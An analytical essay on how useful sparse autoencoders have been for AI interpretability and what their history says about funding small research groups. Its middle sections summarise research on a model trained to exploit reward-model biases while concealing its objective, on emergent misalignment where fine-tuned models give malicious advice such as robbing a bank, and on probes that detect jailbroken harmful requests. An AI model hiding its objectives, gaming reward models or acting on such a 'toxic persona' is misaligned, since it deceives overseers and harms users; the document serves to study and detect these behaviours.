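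Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, offered a partial rebuttal. They labelled features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites whose users tag their posts by topic. For each site they kept the 50 best matches between a feature and a tag, after filtering out features with little effect on the output and rare tags. On several sites these features steered the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, where LoRA scored about 0.6 on this model and SAEs less than 0.2.

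The comparison favors SAEs, though. The LoRA score comes from AxBench's concepts, and prompting also scored higher on the new, simpler concepts than on AxBench's, so LoRA might have too. Jørgensen and Hansen selected the most promising features, whereas AxBench sampled from the whole list. They show that some features steer well, but not that an SAE has a good feature for whatever concept a user needs. They concede that prompting remains better, and they describe steering with features as "controlled" damage to the model. That damage makes steering less useful in a product than in research.

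### Sorting text into categories

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property off a model's activations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary probes with probes that use SAE features on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. For the SAE probes, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose activity differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression classifier on them. For the ordinary probes, they used five baseline methods, including logistic regression, on the raw activations.

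SAEs were unlikely to help much when data was plentiful, so the team also tested them with as few as two training examples, with one class making up only 5% of the data, and with up to half of the labels flipped. These conditions ought to favour SAEs, because a probe that chooses among ready-made concepts should have less opportunity to learn noise.

To avoid counting lucky results as wins, the team also tested most conditions by choosing a method for each task on validation data and scoring it on unseen test data. It compared the results using the five baselines alone with those after adding SAE probes. Under normal conditions, an SAE probe was chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance. They gave no meaningful improvement when data were scarce or unbalanced. With flipped labels, where the validation data were also unreliable, the team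 instead compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression and again found no average benefit.

SAE probes also generalized worse to test data that differed from the training data. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. When the team translated the sentences into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64 because the feature did not respond to the French phrase at all. The feature's description, "mentions of living rooms", did not indicate this limitation.

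An earlier Anthropic study by Bricken and colleagues had found a slight advantage for SAE probes in detecting misuse related to biology. They used each feature's highest activity anywhere in the prompt, while Kantamneni and colleagues had read only the last token. When Kantamneni's team switched to the highest activity, SAE probes won 19.6% of comparisons instead of 2.2%. But the Anthropic study had also used the highest value of each raw activation dimension, which makes a poor baseline because a single raw dimension usually has no meaning of its own. Against a probe that learns which tokens to attend to, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.

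SAEs did reveal errors in a well-known set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One feature often disagreed with the labels, and many of the sentences it picked out were in fact ungrammatical. In a sample of the labels, 25% were wrong according to a majority vote of three language models. The feature was considerably more accurate than logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences but about equally accurate overall, so it must have made more mistakes on the correctly labelled ones. The team also found the same labelling errors by inspecting sentences where logistic regression disagreed with the labels.

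### Harmful requests at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind ran its own comparison on a task that matters to a laboratory, detecting whether a user wants help with something harmful. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the results in March 2025. They trained probes on about 4,000 harmful and harmless prompts, some disguised by jailbreaks (wording meant to get past a model's safeguards). They tested the probes on prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks not used in training.

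The team expected ordinary probes to do well on familiar data but hoped SAE probes would generalise better. If "harmful intent" consisted of a few simple concepts, an SAE probe could use those and ignore accidental differences between the datasets.

An ordinary linear probe, which scores activations along one direction, outperformed the SAE probes, with an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on unfamiliar data. The best single SAE features did worse on both. Probes with five or more features were nearly perfect on familiar data but did less well on the new jailbreaks. The team suspected that the Gemma Scope SAEs had been trained on too few real conversations, so they trained them further on chat data. This improved the SAE probes, but they still did worse than the linear probe.

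SAEs did help to prepare the experiment. A feature that responded to question marks was among the best at separating harmful prompts from harmless ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this and other accidental differences before training the final probes, so SAEs contributed to the linear probe's excellent score. The researchers thought they might never have noticed the problem if they had used only linear probes, though they acknowledged that Kantamneni's team found similar problems without SAEs.

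After this project the team gave SAE research a lower priority. The probing result alone didn't justify the decision. The researchers also cited AxBench, the study by Kantamneni's team and a failed attempt to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, and they worried that so few studies showed SAEs beating a good baseline. Nanda also listed known defects, including features that merge several concepts, missing features, and features that fail to activate on text where they should. The team speculated that the field had somewhat over-invested in SAEs. It planned to work instead on comparing models before and after training, on models trained to deceive, and on models that reason step by step.

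### Did the experiment test SAEs or interpretability?

Sam Marks of Anthropic objected in a comment on the post that the probing experiment provided little evidence about SAEs in particular. He argued that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into understandable features might not give better probes. In his view, the experiment tested the hypothesis that classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few sensible concepts, which might be false however good the SAE is.

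A calculation supports him. Suppose harmful intent is the sum of 20 independent features, each with the same variance. A probe that can use only five of them has a correlation of √(5/20) = 0.5 with harmful intent, even if the SAE has found all 20 exactly. A linear probe can learn the direction of the whole sum and reach a correlation of 1. The Google DeepMind team also considered that their linear probe might have picked up a mixture of many concepts.

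Another of the team's results is harder to explain in this way. They trained an ordinary linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, with no limit on how many features could contribute. A perfect SAE would have lost nothing, but this one lowered the probe's AUROC by only 0.002 on familiar test data and by 0.048 on unfamiliar data. Further training on chats reduced the second loss only to 0.039. The SAE had discarded information that mattered for new jailbreaks. Marks accepts that poor reconstruction counts against SAEs specifically.

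Marks also thought that the team had chosen a task where interpretability had little chance of helping. If people can label enough examples, they can train a probe. Interpretability should be more valuable when they can't collect data that separate wanted from unwanted behaviour. He gave the example of a classifier that sorts biographies by profession but partly relies on gender. In earlier work, he and others had used SAE features to remove the gender information without any examples labelled by gender. Researchers later found that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. Marks concluded that the task had been easier than he thought, but still believed that harder problems of this kind exist. Another commenter doubted that they would arise often, since a team willing to put a lot of effort into interpretability could put the same effort into collecting better data.

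Nanda replied that if the case for SAEs is practical, they ought to help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have been content if they had come close to the linear probe's result. This seems a good reason for a laboratory to move its staff to other work. It doesn't show that SAEs are useless, as the team itself said. The team expected them to remain helpful for investigating mysterious failures, and pointed to an experiment that Marks had helped to run.

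### A model with a hidden objective

In that experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked other teams to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues describe the training in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They first trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers during training. According to the documents, reward models have 52 odd preferences, such as liking chocolate in every recipe. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of these preferences and to conceal why it did so. The model also began to exploit the other five, which suggests that it learned a general tendency to do whatever it believed reward models liked.

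Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had access to the model's internals and a sample of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts, and failed. On the fastest team, one researcher found the objective in 90 minutes using an SAE. They gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, looked at which features were active, and found one that responded to training documents about the biases of reward models.

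The organisers at first thought the SAE had uncovered information that was stored in the model but kept out of its answers. They then entered the same sentence into an ordinary semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query, and found the incriminating documents just as effectively. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) explains that the sentence and the documents were both about unintended AI behaviour, so the SAE may only have matched similar topics.

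SAEs had a clearer advantage when the researchers started from the strange behaviour. If an auditor notices chocolate in an omelette recipe and uses semantic search to find similar text in the training data, the search returns more recipes. When the researchers looked at the features that were active while the model wrote the recipe, they found some for cooking and others for reward-model biases. By switching the bias features on and off, they could confirm that these features caused the model to add chocolate, which semantic search can't show.

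The audit is still weak evidence that laboratories need SAEs. All the successful teams found the answer in the training data, and the team that failed had access to neither the data nor the model's internals, so the results can't show how much each kind of access helped. A real model's bad behaviour may also not come from a small set of documents. Anthropic concluded that its work so far did not show whether interpretability is useful for audits in practice.

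### Explaining what training changed

OpenAI used an SAE to study emergent misalignment, an effect that had surprised researchers. A model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, may give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect by fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

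To find out what had changed, they trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle layer and compared activity before and after fine-tuning:

1. They ran both versions of the model on 44 questions likely to bring out misaligned answers, and measured how much each feature's average activity had risen.
2. They kept 1,000 candidates on this basis and added each feature's direction to the activations of the original model, to see which ones made it misbehave.
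3. They adjusted the strength for each feature so that at most 10% of answers were incoherent, and kept the ten features with the strongest effect on misalignment.
4. They read the texts that activated these ten features to work out what they stood for.

The most effective feature seemed to represent a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. It was active in all the misaligned models the team examined, and it sometimes signaled misalignment before ordinary tests found any misaligned answers.

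This is probably the best case for the practical value of SAEs. Researchers didn't have to guess beforehand that a persona was involved, and they could check the result with steering experiments without assuming that the SAE had found the model's true features. It also didn't matter much if the dictionary was incomplete, as long as it contained something relevant. But the SAE wasn't the only source of the persona idea. When OpenAI produced the same effect in reasoning models, the phrase "bad boy persona" appeared in some of the models' written reasoning. The repair didn't need an SAE either, because further training on 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

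Wang and colleagues propose using interpretability as an early-warning system for misbehaviour. Neither this proposal nor Anthropic's practice audit is a case of a laboratory using SAEs to decide whether to release a model, which is the most demanding degree of adoption.

Anthropic's circuit tracing, which uses transcoders in place of ordinary SAEs, has also served more to explain models than to control them. *J-Space* (2026) lists hidden reasoning steps, planning in poetry and circuits for several languages among Anthropic's findings in Claude 3.5 Haiku. These findings taught researchers something about how a model works, but they are hard to compare with a baseline. Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind called the work exciting but saw "a lot of ifs" before SAEs would contribute much to safety that other methods could not.

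The favourable studies, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also used SAEs trained on the companies' own commercial models, while all three sets of negative results relied mainly on Gemma Scope. Better SAEs on more capable models might do better on the same tasks, but outsiders can't check this on Claude or GPT-4o. However, Kantamneni's team repeated its core results on a Llama model with SAEs from another group.

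### Where SAEs stood in 2026

Laboratories' publications give only a partial picture of the tools they use internally, but they do show a change of purpose. Google DeepMind still released Gemma Scope 2 nine months after its negative results. OpenAI's persona study used an SAE to compare two versions of a model. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) also uses OpenAI's method of comparison, to study which training data cause emergent misalignment. It ranks features by how much they shift and takes the 200 largest increases and the 200 largest decreases in each subject area. People then choose the relevant features from their descriptions.

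Linear probes are the obvious replacement for sparse autoencoders when people know what they want to detect. The Google DeepMind team was surprised by how well the probes worked and saw many practical uses for them in monitoring frontier models with little compute. Prompting and fine-tuning have remained better than sparse autoencoders for steering.

In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, introduced the "Jacobian lens", an Anthropic method for reading activations that, according to the published descriptions, doesn't depend on an SAE. *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), a blog post about the paper, says the lens measures an activation's average causal effect on later outputs across many contexts to identify concepts that the model is ready to put into words. An SAE learns its directions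 by rebuilding activations, so the two methods are designed to find different things. A laboratory could use both, and the new lens is not evidence that Anthropic has given up SAEs.

### Did the reasons for uptake predict usefulness?

The numerical measures that helped SAEs spread did not reliably predict how useful they would be. Kantamneni's team tested eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, when researchers were working hard to reduce the error at a given sparsity. Probes built on the newer designs did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Increasing the dictionary size from about 16,000 to 1 million features didn't help much either. Less sparse SAEs gave better probes, even though sparsity is supposed to make the features useful. Google DeepMind's researchers concluded that future work should spend much less effort on improving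 the trade-off between sparsity and error.

A first trial of SAEs took few resources, which wasn't evidence for or against their usefulness but made the method easier to test. Open releases helped people adopt SAEs and also find out where they fail. Because Gemma Scope was freely available, university researchers could compare SAEs with strong baselines. Jørgensen and Hansen could run most of their experiments within a day on one machine.

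The fit between SAEs and a laboratory's research was a somewhat better predictor of their usefulness. Anthropic had originally hoped to list all of a model's features and to catch unexpected problems. SAEs haven't come close to producing a complete list, but their best results have come from helping researchers notice things, such as the question marks in Google DeepMind's data or the persona in GPT-4o. Fit predicted the kind of job SAEs would be good for, but not whether they would do it better than a search engine or a careful reader.

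The comparisons of 2023 showed that SAE features were easier to interpret than neurons, but not whether they were useful. A probing test would have been more informative, because it would have compared SAEs with the methods people would otherwise use for the same task. Even a small group could have run one at the time, since it needs only a finished SAE and some labelled text.

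## How far does the case support funding small groups?

The case gives reasonable support for one kind of grant, to capable people who run cheap experiments on a problem that a laboratory has already published. A small group can train a first SAE, or test one against simpler methods, for a few months' stipends. The case is weak evidence of how often such grants succeed, and it has almost no bearing on grants for speculative theory.

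### Who paid for the work?

Investors, not donors, paid for the first result. In its launch announcement, Conjecture (2022) described itself as a for-profit company and named Nat Friedman, Patrick and John Collison, Andrej Karpathy and Sam Bankman-Fried among its backers. The investment firm Plural also invested, and the company raised about $10 million in 2022. Its founders thought that selling products would let them raise money quickly and leave them as free as possible to expand their research. They planned to study several subjects, including interpretability, where they expected to overlap with Anthropic.

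A donor therefore can't count Conjecture's report as the return on a grant. Conjecture also turned to a different research programme at about the time the report came out, and the researchers who wrote it soon left, so somebody else had to pay for any further work.

Donors did pay for part of the follow-up. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) collects donations and makes mostly small grants, many of them to individuals, for work on catastrophic risks. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *April 2023*, list its grants from January 2022 to April 2023, and Zhang, Parikh and colleagues cover the following 11 months. The two lists contain these payments to members of Cunningham's team:

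| Grantee | Date | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logan Smith | January 2022 | $40,000 | Language-model tools to help alignment researchers |
| Logan Smith | September 2022 | $40,000 | Shard theory, about how rewards in training shape a model's values |
| Hoagy Cunningham | October 2022 | $20,000 | Preventing steganography (hidden messages) in interpretable representations |
| Logan Smith | October 2023 | $40,000 | SAEs for finding features automatically |
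| Hoagy Cunningham | October 2023 | $35,923 | A paper on the sparse coding project, and later research |
| Aidan Ewart | October 2023 | $7,929 | Part-time research on interpreting language models |

The grants in the table total about $184,000. Zhang and colleagues say the fund had supported Smith for two years at $40,000 every six months. That would make four grants, not the three in the table, so the true total may be about $224,000. Only two of the grants, worth $75,923 together, name the SAE project.

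The October 2023 dates look late because the team's paper came out in September. Applicants usually write the stated purposes themselves, and Cunningham's includes drafting the paper, so he presumably applied before it was finished. Some of the money may have paid for work he had already done.

None of the 2022 grants mentions SAEs. The fund had paid Smith to build tools and then to study shard theory, and it had paid Cunningham to study hidden messages. Both switched to SAEs after Conjecture's report, and the fund kept supporting them. As far as these records show, the fund chose people who later found the project, and nobody there chose SAEs in advance.

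### What did the grants buy?

The sums were ordinary for the fund, whose average grant in the earlier period was about $37,000, but small compared with what a laboratory would have paid. Smith's stipend came to $80,000 a year, while Bergal and colleagues say that some grantees could earn over $400,000 a year for similar research at an AI laboratory. The fund often offers about 70% of what it expects someone to earn in industry.

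The team posted its findings as it went and released its code, so anyone, including another student or a rival laboratory, could build on them without asking permission. Conjecture, by contrast, kept research private unless it had passed an internal review. Public results also drew attention to sparse autoencoders when Anthropic was still dividing its effort among several options, and that attention may have mattered more than any single experiment.

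The grants also trained people. Cunningham went on to Anthropic, and other names in the fund's tables turn up later in this history:

- In June 2023 Bart Bussmann received $9,057 for two months to find out whether he was suited to alignment research. He later helped to invent BatchTopK and worked on Matryoshka SAEs.
- In May 2022 Callum McDougall, Lucius Bushnaq and Avery Griffin shared $125,000 to study modularity in neural networks. McDougall was later among Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic and then led Google DeepMind's paper on Gemma Scope 2, and Bushnaq helped to develop parameter decomposition.
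- Monte MacDiarmid, another of Anthropic's authors in 2024, shared $40,000 with Lisa Thiergart to turn existing blog posts about steering models into academic papers.

Bussmann's grant makes funding beginners look particularly worthwhile. But anyone who searches hundreds of grants for people who later became well known will find some. Several of these people might also have entered the field without the money, and the fund's records can't show how many would have.

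Opinions differ on how much the SAE grants achieved. Linchuan Zhang, the later report's main author, called the SAE work by independent researchers and Anthropic "some of the most meaningful advances in AI safety and interpretability in 2023", while admitting to not being an expert. A senior safety researcher who saw a draft strongly disagreed about the independent work. The researcher thought Anthropic's paper was much more valuable because it gave others enough evidence to build on the method, whereas the independent work was inconclusive. Zhang found this plausible but not overwhelmingly convincing, and told a reader that the critic did not work at Anthropic.

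The critic is probably right about what persuaded most of the field. However, Anthropic's researchers cited Cunningham's results as a reason to think the method might work on deeper models. Inconclusive results from one group can therefore still help another decide to fund further work.

### One famous success among hundreds

SAEs are famous, and a funder who hears about a grant because it succeeded learns very little about the grants that failed. Suppose a fund supports 300 independent projects, each with the same probability p of a major success. The probability of at least one is

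```
P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^300

p = 1%:   1 − 0.99^300  =  95%
p = 3%:   1 − 0.97^300  =  99.99%
```

A fund that succeeds three times as often as another is far more valuable, but both will almost certainly have at least one success to cite. Someone who thinks a fund equally likely to have either success rate, and then learns only that it has had at least one success, should raise the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 51%.

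If the same person instead picked a grant at random, followed it up and found a major success, the probability would rise from 50% to 75%, because that result is three times as likely at the higher rate. Nobody came across SAEs this way. Zhang and colleagues chose Smith's grant as a highlight, and they warn that their highlighted grants are probably unrepresentative of the average one.

The fund's actual figures are close to the hypothetical ones. It made 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023 and paid out $12.16 million.

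| If the success rate is | 1% | 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one success in 327 grants | 96% | over 99.99% |
| Expected number of successes | 3.3 | 9.8 |
| Spending per success | $3.7 million | $1.2 million |

The last row gives the relevant price for a donor who can't tell in advance which grants will succeed, because that donor has to pay for the failures too. The two SAE grants cost $75,923 in total, but on this arithmetic a success costs between 16 and 49 times that much.

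Counting the successes would be far more informative than any single story. If someone checked all 327 grants and found exactly three major successes, that would favour the 1% rate over the 3% rate by about 28 to 1. Finding ten would favour the 3% rate by about 90 to 1. A random sample of 30 grants would be too small, because it would contain no successes 74% of the time at the 1% rate and 40% of the time at the 3% rate. Finding none would therefore favour the 1% rate by less than 2 to 1.

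Outsiders can't easily count how many of the fund's grants succeeded. Fifty-two of the grantees in that period asked not to be reported publicly, and many others appear only as "Anonymous". The fund could do the count internally, though it would first have to decide what qualifies as a success and how to divide the credit. SAEs would be hard to count because at least six grants went to members of the team, investors had paid for the idea's first trial, and the 2022 grants were for something else.

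The calculation also assumes, unrealistically, that every grant had the same chance of success. Many of the 327 grants paid for travel, courses or equipment, and some had nothing to do with AI. The success rate for research grants to people like Smith could be well above the fund's average. The SAE case is compatible with that but can't establish it.

### What was the acceleration worth?

A single success can still be worth studying for its size. Sharkey's guess that Conjecture's report saved Anthropic 0.1 to 4 months allows a rough estimate in money. Anthropic's interpretability team grew from five people when Bricken joined to 17 by April 2024, so assume a team of ten in mid-2023, each costing the $400,000 a year that the LTFF mentions:

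```
low:    10 people × 0.1 months  =   1 person-month     ≈  $33,000
high:   10 people × 4 months    =  40 person-months    ≈  $1.3 million
```

This calculation rests on a guess, and nobody at Anthropic has confirmed it. The two grants that name SAEs fall inside the range. They would have saved as much in laboratory labour as they cost if they had brought Anthropic's work forward by about a week. The full $224,000 would have had to bring it forward by about three weeks.

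However, the comparison makes the grants look better than it should, because Sharkey was estimating the effect of Conjecture's report, which investors paid for. The report had three authors. If each spent three months on it (another guess), it took nine person-months, and had to save a team of ten about 0.9 months to make up for that work. That figure is well within Sharkey's range, so the report may have saved more labour than it took, or less.

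The grantees mostly sped up work outside Anthropic. On 17 July 2023, 11 weeks before Anthropic's paper, they reported that SAE features got better automated scores than the alternatives. If five people elsewhere took up SAEs 11 weeks sooner as a result, the gain was about 13 person-months. The number five is invented, but the order of magnitude seems right for a field in which Anthropic counted only about 50 full-time positions a year later.

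Saved labour is also a poor measure of reduced AI risk, which is what a donor wants. Saving a few weeks matters only if the method helps, and SAEs have had mixed results in practice. Anthropic still finds uses for them, and in 2026 it published a note from its fellows programme that calls them "a valuable tool for characterizing important safety behaviors". But if Google DeepMind's researchers are right that the field over-invested in SAEs, some of the attention that the early results attracted would have been better spent elsewhere. Speeding up that excess work has negative value, and Sharkey's range doesn't distinguish it from speeding up useful work.

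### Does the case say anything about theory?

Funders of AI safety also support conceptual alignment research, which the case of SAEs may not justify. The LTFF gave John Wentworth $180,000 in 2022 and $200,000 in 2024 for his work on natural abstractions, five times as much as the two grants that name SAEs. In 2023 it gave Vanessa Kosoy $100,000 for half of her stipend for two years, and MIRI paid the other half.

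Suppose two donors disagree about grants for theoretical research such as Kosoy's and Wentworth's. One thinks 3% of these grants will eventually matter a great deal, and the other thinks only 0.1% will. Both already believed that a cheap experiment on a laboratory's published question would sometimes succeed, so the spread of SAEs didn't surprise them and gives neither a reason to change their mind about theory. The SAE project used public models, gave readable results within weeks and addressed a problem that Anthropic had described in detail. Kosoy's and Wentworth's programmes have few of these properties, so they are too different for the SAE project's success to help predict theirs.

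The fund's success with Smith and Cunningham is only weak evidence that it also chooses theorists well. It may be good at spotting people in general, but theorists' work is harder to check, and its managers judge the two kinds of grant differently. Oliver Habryka, who evaluated Kosoy's application, had engaged relatively little with her central research and had found nobody who could explain it to him in a straightforward way. He relied on references and on her contributions to other discussions, and warned that he didn't much trust his own predictions about the effects. Another manager, who evaluated a $195,000 grant to an interpretability start-up, praised interpretability because other people can easily verify and replicate its results.

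The problem with the strict separation is that people cross it. Smith had a grant for shard theory a year before he had one for SAEs. Alex Turner, who helped to develop shard theory, received his first LTFF grant in 2020 to study when AI designs seek power. Habryka was never very excited about that work or about shard theory, but he ranked the Turner grants among the best the fund had made in recent years because Turner kept producing more insight than Habryka had expected. By 2023 Turner was leading a team that steered language models by adding directions to their activations, which Habryka described as the kind of obvious thing he wanted people to try.

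So a theory grant can support someone who later finds a cheap experiment. This is a reasonable argument for funding theorists who are willing to change subject, but not for funding someone who intends to spend ten years on the same theorems. The case for that person has to rest on the theory itself. The success of SAEs doesn't count against theory either, unless a donor has a fixed budget and had previously underrated cheap experiments.

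Some grants fall in between. In March 2023 the fund gave four people $167,480 to extend *Discovering Latent Knowledge*, one of the experimental papers that followed from ARC's theoretical problem. Thomas Larsen, who evaluated the grant, thought this line of research was not very useful for a full solution but might slightly improve monitoring. The SAE case is better evidence for grants like this one, which test an easier version of a theorist's question.

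### Backing hits or filling gaps

"Hits-based giving" means accepting that most grants will achieve little, in the hope that a few large successes will make up for the rest. If one project has a 2% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and another is certain to produce 1, the risky project is worth twice as much on average. A committee that wants every member to be comfortable with its choice will probably pick the safe one.

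The LTFF tries to correct for this by leaning towards making a grant when one manager is very excited about it and the others are more neutral. Zhang and colleagues explain that such a grant is more likely to be a hit than one that all the managers are happy with but none is thrilled about.

A drawback of the rule is that the most excited manager is often the one who has made the largest mistake. If four managers assess equally good projects with independent errors of the same typical size, the highest of the four estimates will be too high by about one standard deviation on average. The rule helps only if excitement reflects real information, such as knowledge of the applicant that the others lack. A fund could check this by comparing later outcomes for divisive and unanimous grants, although the rarity of hits would again make this slow. It may also have few numerical estimates to compare.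 A representative of the Long-Term Future Fund (2023), replying to a question about its 2023 report, guessed that managers make explicit estimates for 5–20% of grants.

Raising the bar for grants also excludes hits if managers can't recognise them. When money became scarce at the end of 2022, the fund raised its bar enough to have excluded 28% of its earlier grants that year. The new bar would have excluded 28% of the hits if they were spread evenly across those earlier grants, and fewer if the managers' ratings helped predict them. We can't tell from the SAE case which is true, because the fund hasn't published the ratings that Smith and Cunningham received.

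The rival view is that donors should pay for what laboratories will not do anyway. On this view the features that made SAEs easy to adopt are also reasons for a donor to stay away. A method that is cheap, measurable and close to a laboratory's own research is one that the laboratory would probably have tried soon. A made-up example shows the trade-off for two methods that both turn out to work:

```
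close to a laboratory's work:   50% chance of uptake  ×   2 months sooner  =  1 month
ignored by the laboratories:     5% chance of uptake  ×  60 months sooner  =  3 months
```

Here the neglected method is the better bet unless it is less than a third as likely to work as the alternative. The conceptual programmes may well fall below that threshold. The disagreement between the two views often depends on this ratio, which nobody knows.

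The LTFF moved towards filling gaps after SAEs succeeded. Zhang and colleagues announced a higher bar for grants in mechanistic interpretability because money and jobs in the field had become easier to find elsewhere, partly thanks to the fund's own grantees. They called the change mild to moderate, remained broadly optimistic about interpretability, and wanted to encourage work on other agendas. Their reasoning looks sound in hindsight, because by 2026 Anthropic had its own fellows working on new kinds of SAE, so a donor's money would add less to SAE research than it had in early 2023.

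However, a strict version of the same rule would have ruled out the SAE project. Anthropic published its note on dictionary learning on 24 May 2023, before the follow-up team had posted anything. A donor who asked that June whether a laboratory was already working on the idea would have learned that Anthropic was, and might have told Cunningham to choose another subject. The field would then have lost an independent check using different models, and the first results on networks with more than a few layers. Duplication is useful when a result is new and surprising, but much less so once several laboratories have published their own.

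Donors also need to ask what the recipient would have done without the grant. This is harder to judge for an organisation than for one person whose stipend lets them work full-time on a project. In February 2023 the LTFF gave Conjecture $72,827 for a workshop in Japan unrelated to SAEs. Caleb Parikh, the manager responsible, worried that organisations present their most fundable projects to donors and then move their own money to less valuable ones. For this and other reasons, he treated the grant as about a quarter as cost-effective as it might otherwise have been.

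Stipends can leave researchers working alone. When the fund supported Joseph Bloom, another interpretability researcher, in early 2023, Larsen said he thought people were generally more productive at safety organisations than on their own, and encouraged Bloom to apply to some as well. Cunningham's team avoided the worst of this problem because its members worked together, Sharkey supervised them, and they had affiliations with EleutherAI and MATS, a mentoring programme. The LTFF had given MATS $316,000 in 2022 for an early eight-week round. A donor who wants to repeat the SAE success should probably pay for supervision and mentoring as well as stipends.

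### If AI systems can run the cheap experiments

Small groups had an opportunity in 2023 because a few promising ideas remained untested and they had time to try them. AI systems that write code, train small models and check a score could remove this opportunity. At least one project outside the laboratories has already used AI agents to try SAE variants and evaluate them with SAEBench. We can only infer how far this will go and how it will affect small groups.

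Testing an SAE variant is close to an ideal task for such a system. The code and models are public, a run is short, and the result is a number, so the work mainly takes people's time, which automation would reduce. If a laboratory can test 20 variants over a weekend, a stipend for somebody to test one over six months would speed up research very little.

Automation would make small groups cheaper to run too, so it doesn't obviously favour the laboratories. But when labour is no longer the main constraint, computing power and access to the best models matter more, and laboratories have more of both. A small group's advantage in carrying out a well-defined experiment would probably shrink first.

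A small group's advantage in choosing what to test might last longer. Agents told to reduce reconstruction error might have reached the newer SAE designs sooner, but those designs didn't give significantly better probes. The field lacked an early comparison with simple methods on a practical task, and laboratories that had just announced a promising method had less reason than an outsider to look for its failures. Google DeepMind did publish its own negative results, but only after two years of enthusiasm.

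If this is right, a donor who once paid a beginner to implement an idea should now pay more for the design of tests, and for people who have no stake in the results. The value of small grants as training would change too. Bussmann's two months cost $9,057 and helped to start a research career. A beginner whose experiments an AI system could do in an afternoon needs another way to show donors promise.
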